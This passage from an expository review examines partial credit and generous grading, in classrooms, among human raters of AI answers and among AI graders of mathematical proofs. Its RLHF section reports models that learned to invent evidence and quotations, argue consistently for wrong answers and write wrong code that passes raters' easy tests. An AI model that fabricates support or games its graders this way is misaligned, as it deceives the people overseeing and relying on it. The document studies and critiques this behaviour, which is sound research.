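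The rubric had 10 points: 2 for describing the problem, 2.5 for naming and justifying the physical principles, 3 for applying them properly, 1 for the mathematics, and 1.5 for a reasonable answer. Four of the researchers used it to agree on reference scores of 6.5 for the explained solution and 4 for the terse one. The scores the assistants gave with the same rubric averaged 8.0 and 6.1.

Much of their generosity to the terse solution came from the points for naming and justifying principles. *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, 2017), which covers the same 15 people, reports that 73% of the assistants found that the student had invoked useful principles and 60% found that the student had justified them, although the solution contains no words. The justification points, at least, can fairly be called false positives. The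 student may well have had a good reason in mind, but the criterion is about what is on the page, and the student wrote no justification.

The interviews help to explain how this happened. One assistant was sure that a student in a quiz "did part of it in his mind". Another used to write such answers himself and felt he could tell what students meant by them. If a grader fills gaps in a solution from his own knowledge, he will fill them when he applies a criterion too, unless the rubric tells him not to. (Anyone who writes a marking scheme for AI-written proofs has to decide the same thing about unstated steps.)

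The training course also included small-group and class discussions about why students should show their reasoning. At the end of the semester, the assistants marked the solutions again without the rubric. The explained solution averaged 8.2 and the terse one 7.7, and only one assistant had switched preference from the terse solution to the explained one. The 2016 study had a similar result with less training. After one round of discussion and a semester of teaching, the 18 assistants who marked the solutions again favoured the terse one by 1.7 points, up from 0.7.

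Fifteen assistants are a small group, and none of these studies had a comparison group without training. The assistants also marked prepared solutions by students they had never met. The reference scores reflect the views of researchers who built their preference for explanation into the rubric, so an assistant whose scores differ isn't always wrong. About half of the assistants (53%) objected that the rubric left them too little freedom or made them take points off a correct answer. One who did change his mind said it was because of his own students, some of whom wrote down the right equations with "NO idea what they're doing".

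### Points for the right words

When the final answer to a physics problem is right, a grader may feel that only a visible mistake justifies taking points off. Written explanations in chemistry have no single final answer to check. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) asked 29 chemistry instructors, 22 of them graduate students, to mark real exam answers to conceptual questions. The researchers picked typical answers that they expected graders to judge partly correct.

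The instructors gave 268 marks and disagreed widely. Three of the 12 answers received every possible mark from zero to full. Some instructors marked only what the student had written, while others inferred what the student understood. Among experienced instructors, those who inferred understanding gave an average answer about 11 percentage points more, other things being equal. First-year graduate instructors gave higher marks overall but showed no such difference. Because the instructors chose their own approach, the 11-point difference is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the physics interviews, where graders who took on the burden of proof gave higher marks.

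Eleven of the 29 instructors said that they try to "find something to give points for", a habit not seen in the marks for the terse solution. One gave a point for a single sentence about resonance, a concept in chemical bonding, because the student had evidently been paying attention when the professor said it. Others looked for key words. One student's answer contained two contradictory statements. An instructor who read it as a whole gave it 0 out of 6, while another counted the correct pieces separately and gave it 3.

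How a grader counts points seems to matter. A student benefits from writing less when the grader starts from full marks and subtracts for errors, but from writing more, including things the student can't connect, when the grader starts from zero and adds points for correct fragments. *Look at an exam, see a job application*, a teacher's opinion column from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), gives an example of the second incentive. A question asks for two intermediates of the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions in cells. A student lists three, one of them wrong, and argues that the wrong one shouldn't count. Accepting this argument would invite every student to list whatever comes to mind, so the teacher subtracts the error and gives 1 point out of 2. The column draws on experience and presents no data.

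### When partial credit helps students learn

These findings concern only the marks, and there is little evidence on whether partial credit changes what students learn. The available studies compare whole classes, and in most of them several things changed at once.

*A study of the effects of different scoring plans on student performance* (Pawliczek, 1975) comes closest to isolating the effect of partial credit. Two sections of an elementary accounting course were taught the same way but marked differently. In one section, students got credit for a business transaction only if they recorded all of it correctly. In the other, they also got points for the correct parts of a faulty record. Pawliczek argued that such points mislead students into thinking they have learned enough, and that no accountant ever has to record part of a transaction.

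After six weeks, both sections took the same test. The section without partial credit did better, despite a lower starting average on an aptitude test, and its students gave fewer of what Pawliczek calls "impossible answers". He then marked nearly everyone without partial credit for the rest of the semester, and by the final exam the section that had received partial credit had roughly caught up. This recovery strengthens the case that the marking caused the gap. Still, the experiment compared only two classes, three students dropped out of one of them, and Pawliczek discusses experimenter bias as a possible criticism.

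Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald (2019), in *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses*, describe how students can earn partial credit without understanding the material. Students memorise solved problems, match each exam question to the closest one, and write down that solution with a few changes to make it look relevant. Graders who give points for a "correct approach" find it hard to tell this from an honest attempt. The account comes from informal experiments and conversations with students at Michigan State University, and the paper gives no count of how many students did this.

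Averill and colleagues tried to make the strategy useless by giving 100% for a correct and well-supported solution, 80% for one with a minor slip, and nothing for one with a conceptual error. Sections taught this way averaged about 15 to 30 points higher out of 100 on a common final exam than sections with ordinary partial credit. The marking rule probably doesn't account for all of this large difference, because the new course also had many more exams, let students retake each midterm, dropped graded homework, and taught a step-by-step method for each type of problem. The control sections also had a different instructor, and graders marked everyone's final exam by the strict rule, which only the students in the new sections had practised under.

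Both experiments still gave credit for incomplete mastery. Pawliczek's students could earn credit for the transactions they got right even if they got others wrong. The Michigan exams included short questions on single concepts and on single steps of longer problems, so students who could do only part of a long problem could still earn points by completing a smaller task. The stricter classes stopped giving credit for a defective piece of work. A reasonable reading is that partial credit does less harm when it rewards a small task the student has finished than when a grader has to guess how much of a large one the student understood.

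Students can also earn partial credit after an exam by analyzing their mistakes. Hieb and Bego (2020), in *Turning the Tables on Partial Credit*, tested such a scheme in a linear algebra course for engineers. A computer marked each answer right or wrong. Students could then review their scanned work, classify each error, and explain what a correct solution required. If the instructor agreed, they got back 95% of the points for a careless error and 40% for a more serious one, a share that fell to 20% by the last exam.

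This rewards an accurate statement of what went wrong, which neither the terse solution nor the polished proof offers. It also gives students an obvious reason to call every error careless, but the instructor was surprised to find that they often described minor slips as fundamental mistakes.

The effect on learning is uncertain. Hieb and Bego compared 91 students graded under this scheme in 2019 with 96 from the year before, whose graders had assigned partial credit in the usual way. The 2019 class did better on almost the same final exam, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.064), and the year accounted for under 2% of the variation in scores. Graders also used detailed rubrics for the final in 2019 and none in 2018, which alone could have changed the average. The paper concludes that the scheme "successfully increased the final exam score",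 which is a stronger claim than these results support.

These comparisons provide little evidence about beginners who would otherwise earn nothing, which is the case where reinforcement learning most needs partial credit. A student who gets zero can still read the correct solution, ask the teacher or retake the exam, but a policy trained by GRPO learns nothing from 16 failed attempts with equal scores. Classroom results that favour strict marking therefore don't carry over directly to such training.

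### Blank answers

When almost any attempt earns points, students who write nothing lose them. Paul, Webb and Chessey (2026), in *Missing Data on Physics Exams*, looked at who these students are. They used about 1.3 million marks from exams in a series of introductory physics courses between 1997 and 2014, and concentrated on the first two courses. They also checked the marking rubrics for about 200 of the problems. Of the rubrics that allowed a zero, 95% reserved it for answers that were blank or nearly so, which meant that even a poor attempt usually earned some credit.

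In the first course, students left about 1.8% of answers blank. The rate was about 1.5% for students who had a parent with a bachelor's degree and did not belong to a racial or ethnic group historically marginalised in science. It was about 3.0% for first-generation college students who belonged to such a group. The rate did not differ between men and women, which corrects a finding in the team's earlier work.

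Weaker knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap. Among students whose completed answers averaged a middle B or better, the rate of blanks was again about twice as high in the doubly disadvantaged group. Across all students, the share of blanks correlated only weakly with the share of A grades on other answers (−0.31), while the share of poor answers correlated strongly with it (−0.74).

Blank answers lowered course grades, especially under percentage marking, where a zero is far below the lowest passing mark. Among students with a similar share of A grades on individual answers, those who left at least one blank had lower course grades than those who left none. The difference was about 0.3 points in classes that used percentages, roughly the difference between a B and a B minus, and about 0.09 points in classes that used a four-point scale.

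Paul and colleagues quote a student from Chessey's dissertation on writing something rather than leaving a blank: "You shouldn't be writing bullshit answers, but you have to." The student felt "a little dirty" about it but wanted a good grade. This is direct testimony that partial credit can lead someone to write filler they would rather not write, but it comes from only one student. None of the classroom studies here measured how much filler students write, or whether they write more of it for generous graders.

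The exam records also don't show why students left blanks. Some may have refused to bluff, and Paul and colleagues suggest that family values could play a part, but others may have run out of time. The exams themselves clearly affected how many students left blanks. In 11 of 108 classes, fewer than 10% of students left any answer blank all term, while in another 11 more than 74% did. Whether a student left a blank in the first course only weakly predicted whether they would in the second (a correlation of 0.11), which counts against a simple division into honest students and bluffers.

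Paul and colleagues recommend shorter exams, retakes, and marking scales on which a zero lowers a student's grade less. These measures would reduce the number of blank answers or their effect on grades, but they wouldn't give students a reason to write "I can't justify this step" instead of filler. To do that, graders would have to give the admission more points than the filler.

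## Experiments with people who rate AI answers

A physics teacher who marks the stone problem knows the subject and could check every line with enough patience. People who rate AI answers often don't know the subject and may have only a few minutes. They can still see how long an answer is, how sure it sounds and how much work seems to have gone into it, and they may be tempted to judge it by those things.

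### Signs of effort

The best-known experiments on effort involved no AI. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues told some people that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem and others that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, people judged two paintings by the same artist. Half believed that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and half believed the reverse. Each group tended to favour the painting it thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours no less than novices did.

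In the third experiment, people rated medieval arms and armour from pictures. They rated a piece higher if they thought the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was in low resolution. People seem to rely more on effort when quality is hard to judge, as it is for someone rating an AI answer on an unfamiliar subject.

The effect is less dependable than these results suggest. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments online. The painting result held up on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for pay. The poem result did not, and a revised attempt on another site, Prolific, had mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what people infer from effort is easy to change. They reminded some participants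 that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Whether participants took effort as a sign of quality depended on which reminder they received.

Some chatbots display how long they worked on an answer or list the steps they took. This is the same sort of information as the hours spent on the poem, but it may not have the same effect. That would depend largely on what a rater believes about machines. Someone who places little value on a computer's time may not be impressed that a chatbot spent four minutes on an answer.

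### A confident falsehood or an honest "I don't know"

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the errors. Assertive wording made raters notice fewer factual errors. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's wording more assertive.

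Those raters had to find the errors themselves. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people in the United States five pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know, and asked which answer in each pair they preferred. The instructions explained that in one answer ChatGPT acknowledges that it may not know and in the other it gives false information. People chose the false answer in 247 of 355 choices, or 69.6%.

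In a second version, another 80 people also had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. This made little difference, and they picked the falsehood in 68.25% of 400 choices. When they picked the falsehood, they answered the true-or-false question correctly 85% of the time, so most of these participants recognised the falsehood but still preferred it.

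This is worse than the case in the inequality for disguised failures, where the worry was that the grader misses too many of them. If raters knowingly prefer the falsehood, a detected bluff earns more reward than an honest admission (c is greater than h), so a model gets more reward by bluffing even when the grader detects every bluff. A reward model trained on such choices usually turns the difference Δ between two scores into a probability of preference, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ). To match a preference of 69.6%, it has to score the falsehood about 0.83 higher than the admission.

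There are reasons to be cautious about the 70% figure. The significance tests in *Fool Me, Fool Me* treat all the choices as independent, although each person made five. Even if each person's five choices counted as one, though, a 70–30 split among 71 people would be unlikely to arise by chance. In the second version, people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree picked the falsehood 76% of the time, while the other participants, roughly 11 people, picked it 15% of the time. Education made no detectable difference in the first version, so this pattern is hard to explain and makes the sample look odd.

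The participants' stated views also conflicted with their choices. When asked afterwards how important it was for ChatGPT to provide information even if it is incorrect, those in the second version gave an average rating of 1.25 out of 5. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who believe in healthy food but buy junk food. Alternatively, participants may have taken "prefer" to mean which response looked more like an answer, since they had no use for the information and the falsehood could not harm them.

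A related pair of experiments suggests that giving people a reason to care about accuracy can change which answer they prefer. People chose between an ordinary answer and the same answer with its true statements in bold and its false ones crossed out. When they only had to choose, 60% preferred the unmarked version. When they then had to judge whether a sentence was true, with the same 30-second wait for mistakes, this fell to 51%, which shows no clear preference. The marks helped people with that task, whereas an admission of ignorance gave them nothing useful.

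### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the chance that a model had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

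So DeepSeek had a practical reason to match its preferred and rejected answers for length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report in *A Long Way to Go* that a model wrote longer answers of lower quality after training against a reward model learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Developers can see that answers are getting longer, but it is much harder to notice that a model has become better at defending wrong ones.

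### Training against raters who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens. They compared what people thought of a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answer.

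The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one and argued for its choice. Raters got the passage, the question and the argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was correct, though most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length.

The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on an example and check the output. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Raters had 10 minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

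The team hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task, it hired 10 engineering and computer science students. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless raters. The raters had reason to try hard because they earned $3 for a correct reading judgment but $1.50 for a wrong one, and up to $9 for a programming judgment. They didn't know whether an answer came from the trained model or the earlier one.

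Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgments of arguments in an earlier experiment. The other learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better answer.

The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so it built a substitute that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. It chose two because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This is an extreme form of partial credit: a program that passes only those two tests out of 34 earns as much as one that passes all 34. The substitute's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two raters and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts.

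Training barely changed how often the models were right. It changed the raters' verdicts considerably:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

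The false positive rate covers only questions where the model was wrong both before and after training. The increases in the paper's abstract, 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time about a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

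The error rate rose for most individual raters (71% and 76% on the reading task and 90% on programming), so a few gullible raters can't explain the overall increase. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since they used their full 3 minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

As a check, the team also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. Those models got more answers right, and their mistakes misled raters much less than the mistakes of models trained on the flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning itself therefore wasn't the cause.

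### What the trained models did differently

On the reading task, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsense or supported the other answer. After RLHF, the evidence it invented was more relevant and convincing. The trained model made up a passage full of economic statistics to argue for a wrong answer about open-access journals, and a rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also picked real fragments of the reading passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

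The arguments also became more consistent. The earlier model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, a contradiction that raters could easily catch. The trained model's arguments supported one answer throughout, which removed one of the few clues a hurried reader could use. Their faulty reasoning about causes was also harder to spot.

On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, usually three to five. They had fewer helper functions (separate named pieces of code) and more tangled loops and conditions. They also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, but it was clear enough for a rater to see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program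 passed only 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow it but accepted it after it passed the three tests they wrote.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation that also fits is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and people in a hurry write easy tests, so the programs passed those too. The team had designed the reward to resemble the raters' checks.

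The paper also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the wrong programs. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. This model may have had no internal sign of deceit to detect, since it may simply have produced whatever earned reward.

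### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the reading experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the starting model that came with the published code chose B 88.5% of the time. They went through the code to find out why.

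They found that the reward models were never given the passage. The models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could judge whether it sounded right but couldn't check it against the text. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy was given part of it, so a reader could hardly have noticed the problem from the table.

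The code cut the policy's input to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. If 88% of questions are unanswerable, a model that answers the others correctly and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, will be right 12% + 44% = 56% of the time. The original model started at about 52%. Honest work could have raised its accuracy by about four points, and the reward model couldn't have detected the improvement.

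They then fixed the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching the policy from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

This is strong evidence that the missing text mattered, though the repair changed several things at once. The reward model's new instructions also described a system that marked which quotations matched the story word for word, and inventing quotations had been one of the original model's main methods. When the critics kept the newer policy and the new instructions but removed the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance. They report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, but they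 count it as reward hacking only when reward rises and accuracy falls. That definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense writing that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the training for this task, and they doubt that the cuts account for most of the effect there.

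### The reply, and what survives

In a reply published with an online version of the critique, the original team defended the flaws as part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the passage simulates realistic supervision, because people with little time can't check a long text. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that while the leading laboratories can afford to train on long texts, many other companies may not be able to. They hadn't told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. They called the work a "model organism", meaning a model in which researchers deliberately produce a problem to study it.

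That last description is hard to reconcile with the paper, which presents its training as standard practice and contrasts it with studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. The comparison with hurried people is also only partly right, because a person with 3 minutes and the passage can look up a quotation, as some of the raters did, while a reward model without the passage can't check anything. In the earlier experiments that the reply cites as precedent, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second debater arguing the opposite side.

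The critique did not repeat the part of the study with people, and it gives no reason to doubt the finding that 35 attentive, paid readers accepted 65% or 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, up from 41% or 47%. The reading experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, if the model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise one. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the chance of detection was close to zero and there was almost nothing to gain from an honest attempt.

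The reading results don't support the broader claim that ordinary RLHF does this by default. With the text restored, the model had a better way to earn reward and learned to use it. It might still have become more persuasive on the 28% of questions it got wrong, but checking that would require another round of human ratings.

The programming result is more convincing. The model could read most of the problems in full, and its reward relied on too few tests, a flaw that real graders share. However, the effect might be smaller without the length limits, and the evidence comes from only ten raters and one model with 7 billion parameters.

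### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that the effect has already appeared in deployed products. But those cases came from user feedback, and Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows much about training on the judgments of paid annotators.

The distinction matters because a developer controls an annotator's working conditions. It can supply the source text, allow an hour when 3 minutes is too short, hire someone who knows the subject, and pay for accuracy. A user who picks the better of two answers has no instructions, often doesn't know the correct answer, and loses nothing immediately by choosing wrongly.

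However, the experiments don't divide neatly along that line. Users cast the Chatbot Arena votes used to train one of the reward models, but the people who later judged its results were paid for being right. Participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* were paid the same 50 cents whichever answer they chose. They behaved much as one would fear users would, even though they had been told that one answer was false. Raters whose pay doesn't depend on accuracy have no more reason than users to choose the honest answer.

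## Tests of AI graders against expert marks on mathematical proofs

The raters in those experiments had too little time, knowledge or reason to care about the answer. An AI grader might do better because it can read every line of a long solution and draw on a good deal of mathematics. Proofs are a good way to test this because experts who take their time can usually settle whether a proof is correct, and contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) already give unfinished solutions a mark from 0 to 7.

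A computer can settle correctness even more firmly if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. *FormalProofBench* (2026) points out that a formal proof either passes the check or fails it, while a proof in ordinary language can contain errors that human and AI graders miss. But a formal check gives no partial credit, and most people still write proofs in ordinary language.

### How a marking scheme divides seven points

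A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. *MathArena* (2025) is a project that tests models on recent contests. Contest organisers typically don't publish their marking schemes, so the project's expert graders write their own and include points for partial progress.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A polynomial P of degree n has no repeated roots, and 0 is not a root. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a root that isn't a real number. The solution supposes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction:

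| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to consider k + 1 of the roots, so that n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Leave out one root at a time. This gives n polynomials, each with a zero among its n − 2 inner coefficients, so two of them have a zero in the same place | 2 |
| Deduce that the polynomial without either of those two roots has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only real, distinct roots | 2 |

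A solution that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed argument for the last step gets at most 5. A solution loses a point for small gaps. The scheme gives no points for merely stating theorems or working through particular examples, which are easy ways to appear to make progress.

The scheme also gives no credit for admitting a gap. The models that wrote the proofs were told that it was "much preferable" to indicate uncertainty than to make incorrect claims. But under this scheme, as under the rubric for n⁵ − n, a solution that admits a gap gets the same mark as one that bluffs past it, provided both have the same valid steps and the grader notices the bluff.

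Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions. Experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. When they reviewed earlier versions, they complained mainly that many gave points "merely for stating a lemma, definition, or formula". A scheme written by AI can therefore reward apparent progress, and a grader that follows it exactly will too.

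### Grading without a scheme

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro marks proofs when given only the problem and the solution. They told it to analyse each proof step by step, find all the errors, and then choose a mark from 0 for "no progress" to 7 for "perfect". One set of proofs contained the model's own solutions to 90 hard problems from IMO shortlists. The other, from MathArena, contained solutions by 12 models to problems from the 2025 IMO and USA olympiad.

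The model was good at telling complete solutions from incomplete ones, but much worse at deciding how many marks an incomplete one deserved. It almost never gave less than 3, the mark for "partial progress", even when the experts had given 0.

On the MathArena set, the model's marks differed from the experts' by 2.3 points on average. A grader that gave every solution the average mark would have been off by only about 1.9. To balance the data, the researchers had dropped roughly six out of seven solutions that experts had given zero. Including them would probably have made the error larger, because the model marks such solutions most generously.

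Partial credit is harder to judge than whether a proof fails, as Mahdavi and colleagues explain. To reject a proof, a grader only needs to find one step that fails. To judge how far an incomplete proof has got, it has to know how much is left, and so whether the chosen approach can lead to a proof. Being able to solve the problem another way isn't enough. The agents in the grid experiments had the same trouble with straight-line distance.

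They then gave the model a map. They collected correct solutions from an online forum, and the model picked the ones most similar to the proof in front of it, broke them into main ideas, divided 7 points among these, and marked the proof against the result. The average errors, in points out of 7, were:

| What the grader used | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
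| A similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference solution and a scheme made from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for intermediate results reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |

On the MathArena set, giving the grader a reference solution barely helped until the model turned it into a marking scheme. Averaging several attempts at the same mark didn't consistently help most versions of the grader, so its errors weren't mainly random, and it was repeatedly too generous to the same proofs.

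### How much the scheme helps, and whom

Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a dataset in which six models graded the same proofs with different kinds of help. It has 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, and 435 solutions by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Three experts shared the marking. More than one of them marked 41% of the solutions, and in those cases their first marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

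The median mark was 1 out of 7 and the mean 2.38, according to Ma and colleagues, so most of the work was poor and a generous grader had plenty of chances to go wrong. Without help, all six did. The table gives the average difference between their marks and the experts', in points out of 7:

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
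| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Again the scheme helped more than the reference solution. Oddly, all six graders gave higher marks when they had the reference solution as well as the scheme. Perhaps a grader that can see the full solution fills in steps missing from the work it is marking, as the physics teaching assistants did with the three-line solution, but the experiment doesn't test this.

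Without help, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too many. It gave proofs that deserved 5 to 7 about 0.8 points fewer than it did with both kinds of help, so its marks were squeezed toward the middle of the scale. Its marks were also 1.4 points too high on problems that o3 itself could hardly solve, where partial credit matters most for training a model.

The difference can be large. Without help, o3 called one proof for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the scheme and reference solution, it identified a central inequality that fails in some cases and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved proofs with sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors. Polish may explain the higher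 marks, but they don't say how often the other proofs were just as polished. All the proofs came from the same three models, which tend to write fluently whether or not they are right.

ProofGrader, the best grader in the study, took the median of five marks by o3 with both kinds of help. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, with 10.8% more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. It gave too many points to solutions laid out like the marking scheme, with the expected lemmas and final condition, even when the central claim was false. It gave too few to solutions that began with a mistake and then started again correctly, because it counted the abandoned attempt against the final one.

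Some of this accuracy comes from giving the grader the same scheme that the experts used. With only a reference solution, a single mark by o3 was off by 1.33 points on average. Adding the experts' scheme reduced this error to 0.96, while adding a newly generated scheme for the same problem reduced it only to 1.16 or 1.20. A different scheme from the experts' therefore gave between a third and a half of the improvement. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar grader, which received a reference solution and guidelines for each problem, but still uses human experts for all its main results.

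### Proofs from university courses

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested AI graders on university mathematics instead of contest problems. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1. A mark of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the most generous of seven AI graders, passed 90.2%.

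The first column of figures below shows how far each grader's average mark exceeded the experts' average of 0.795 when both used the same rubric. The error rates in the other two columns come from a second run with a stricter rubric, which also penalised proofs for using theorems too advanced for the course.

| Grader | Excess in average mark | False positives among failing proofs | Good proofs failed |
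|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.106 | 72.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.083 | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.061 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.060 | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.040 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | +0.037 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +0.035 | 34.4% | 11.0% |

The grader passed a third of the proofs that experts had failed, even though its marks were on average only 0.035 higher than theirs. The average difference was small because two thirds of the proofs were good, which left little room to overmark them.

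A pass rate close to the experts' can be just as misleading. With the experts' own rubric, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' rate than any other grader came. But it failed 12.3% of the good proofs and passed 39.6% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 594 of the 677 good ones and 128 of the 323 bad ones. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total, but about one in six of the proofs it passes is bad.

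The inflation also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. These peak figures appear in the paper's abstract, where they are easy to mistake for overall averages. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 lower than the experts, probably because they penalised routine steps that an expert takes for granted.

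In some cases, AI graders gave much more credit than experts did. One solution assumed what it was supposed to prove, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. The expert noticed the circular reasoning and gave it 0.5, but all seven AI graders gave it full marks. Another solution stopped just after restating the theorem and announcing a proof in both directions. Experts gave such fragments 0, but five AI graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75. Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that some AI graders accept openings even when no solution follows.

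Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that AI graders reward solutions for looking like proofs. The truncated solution is good evidence for this, since it had nothing to reward except its appearance. The graders' written reasons are weaker evidence, because each grader had to give a number alone before explaining it. The explanation may have little to do with how the grader chose the number, and having to answer with only a number may have made some graders worse at grading.

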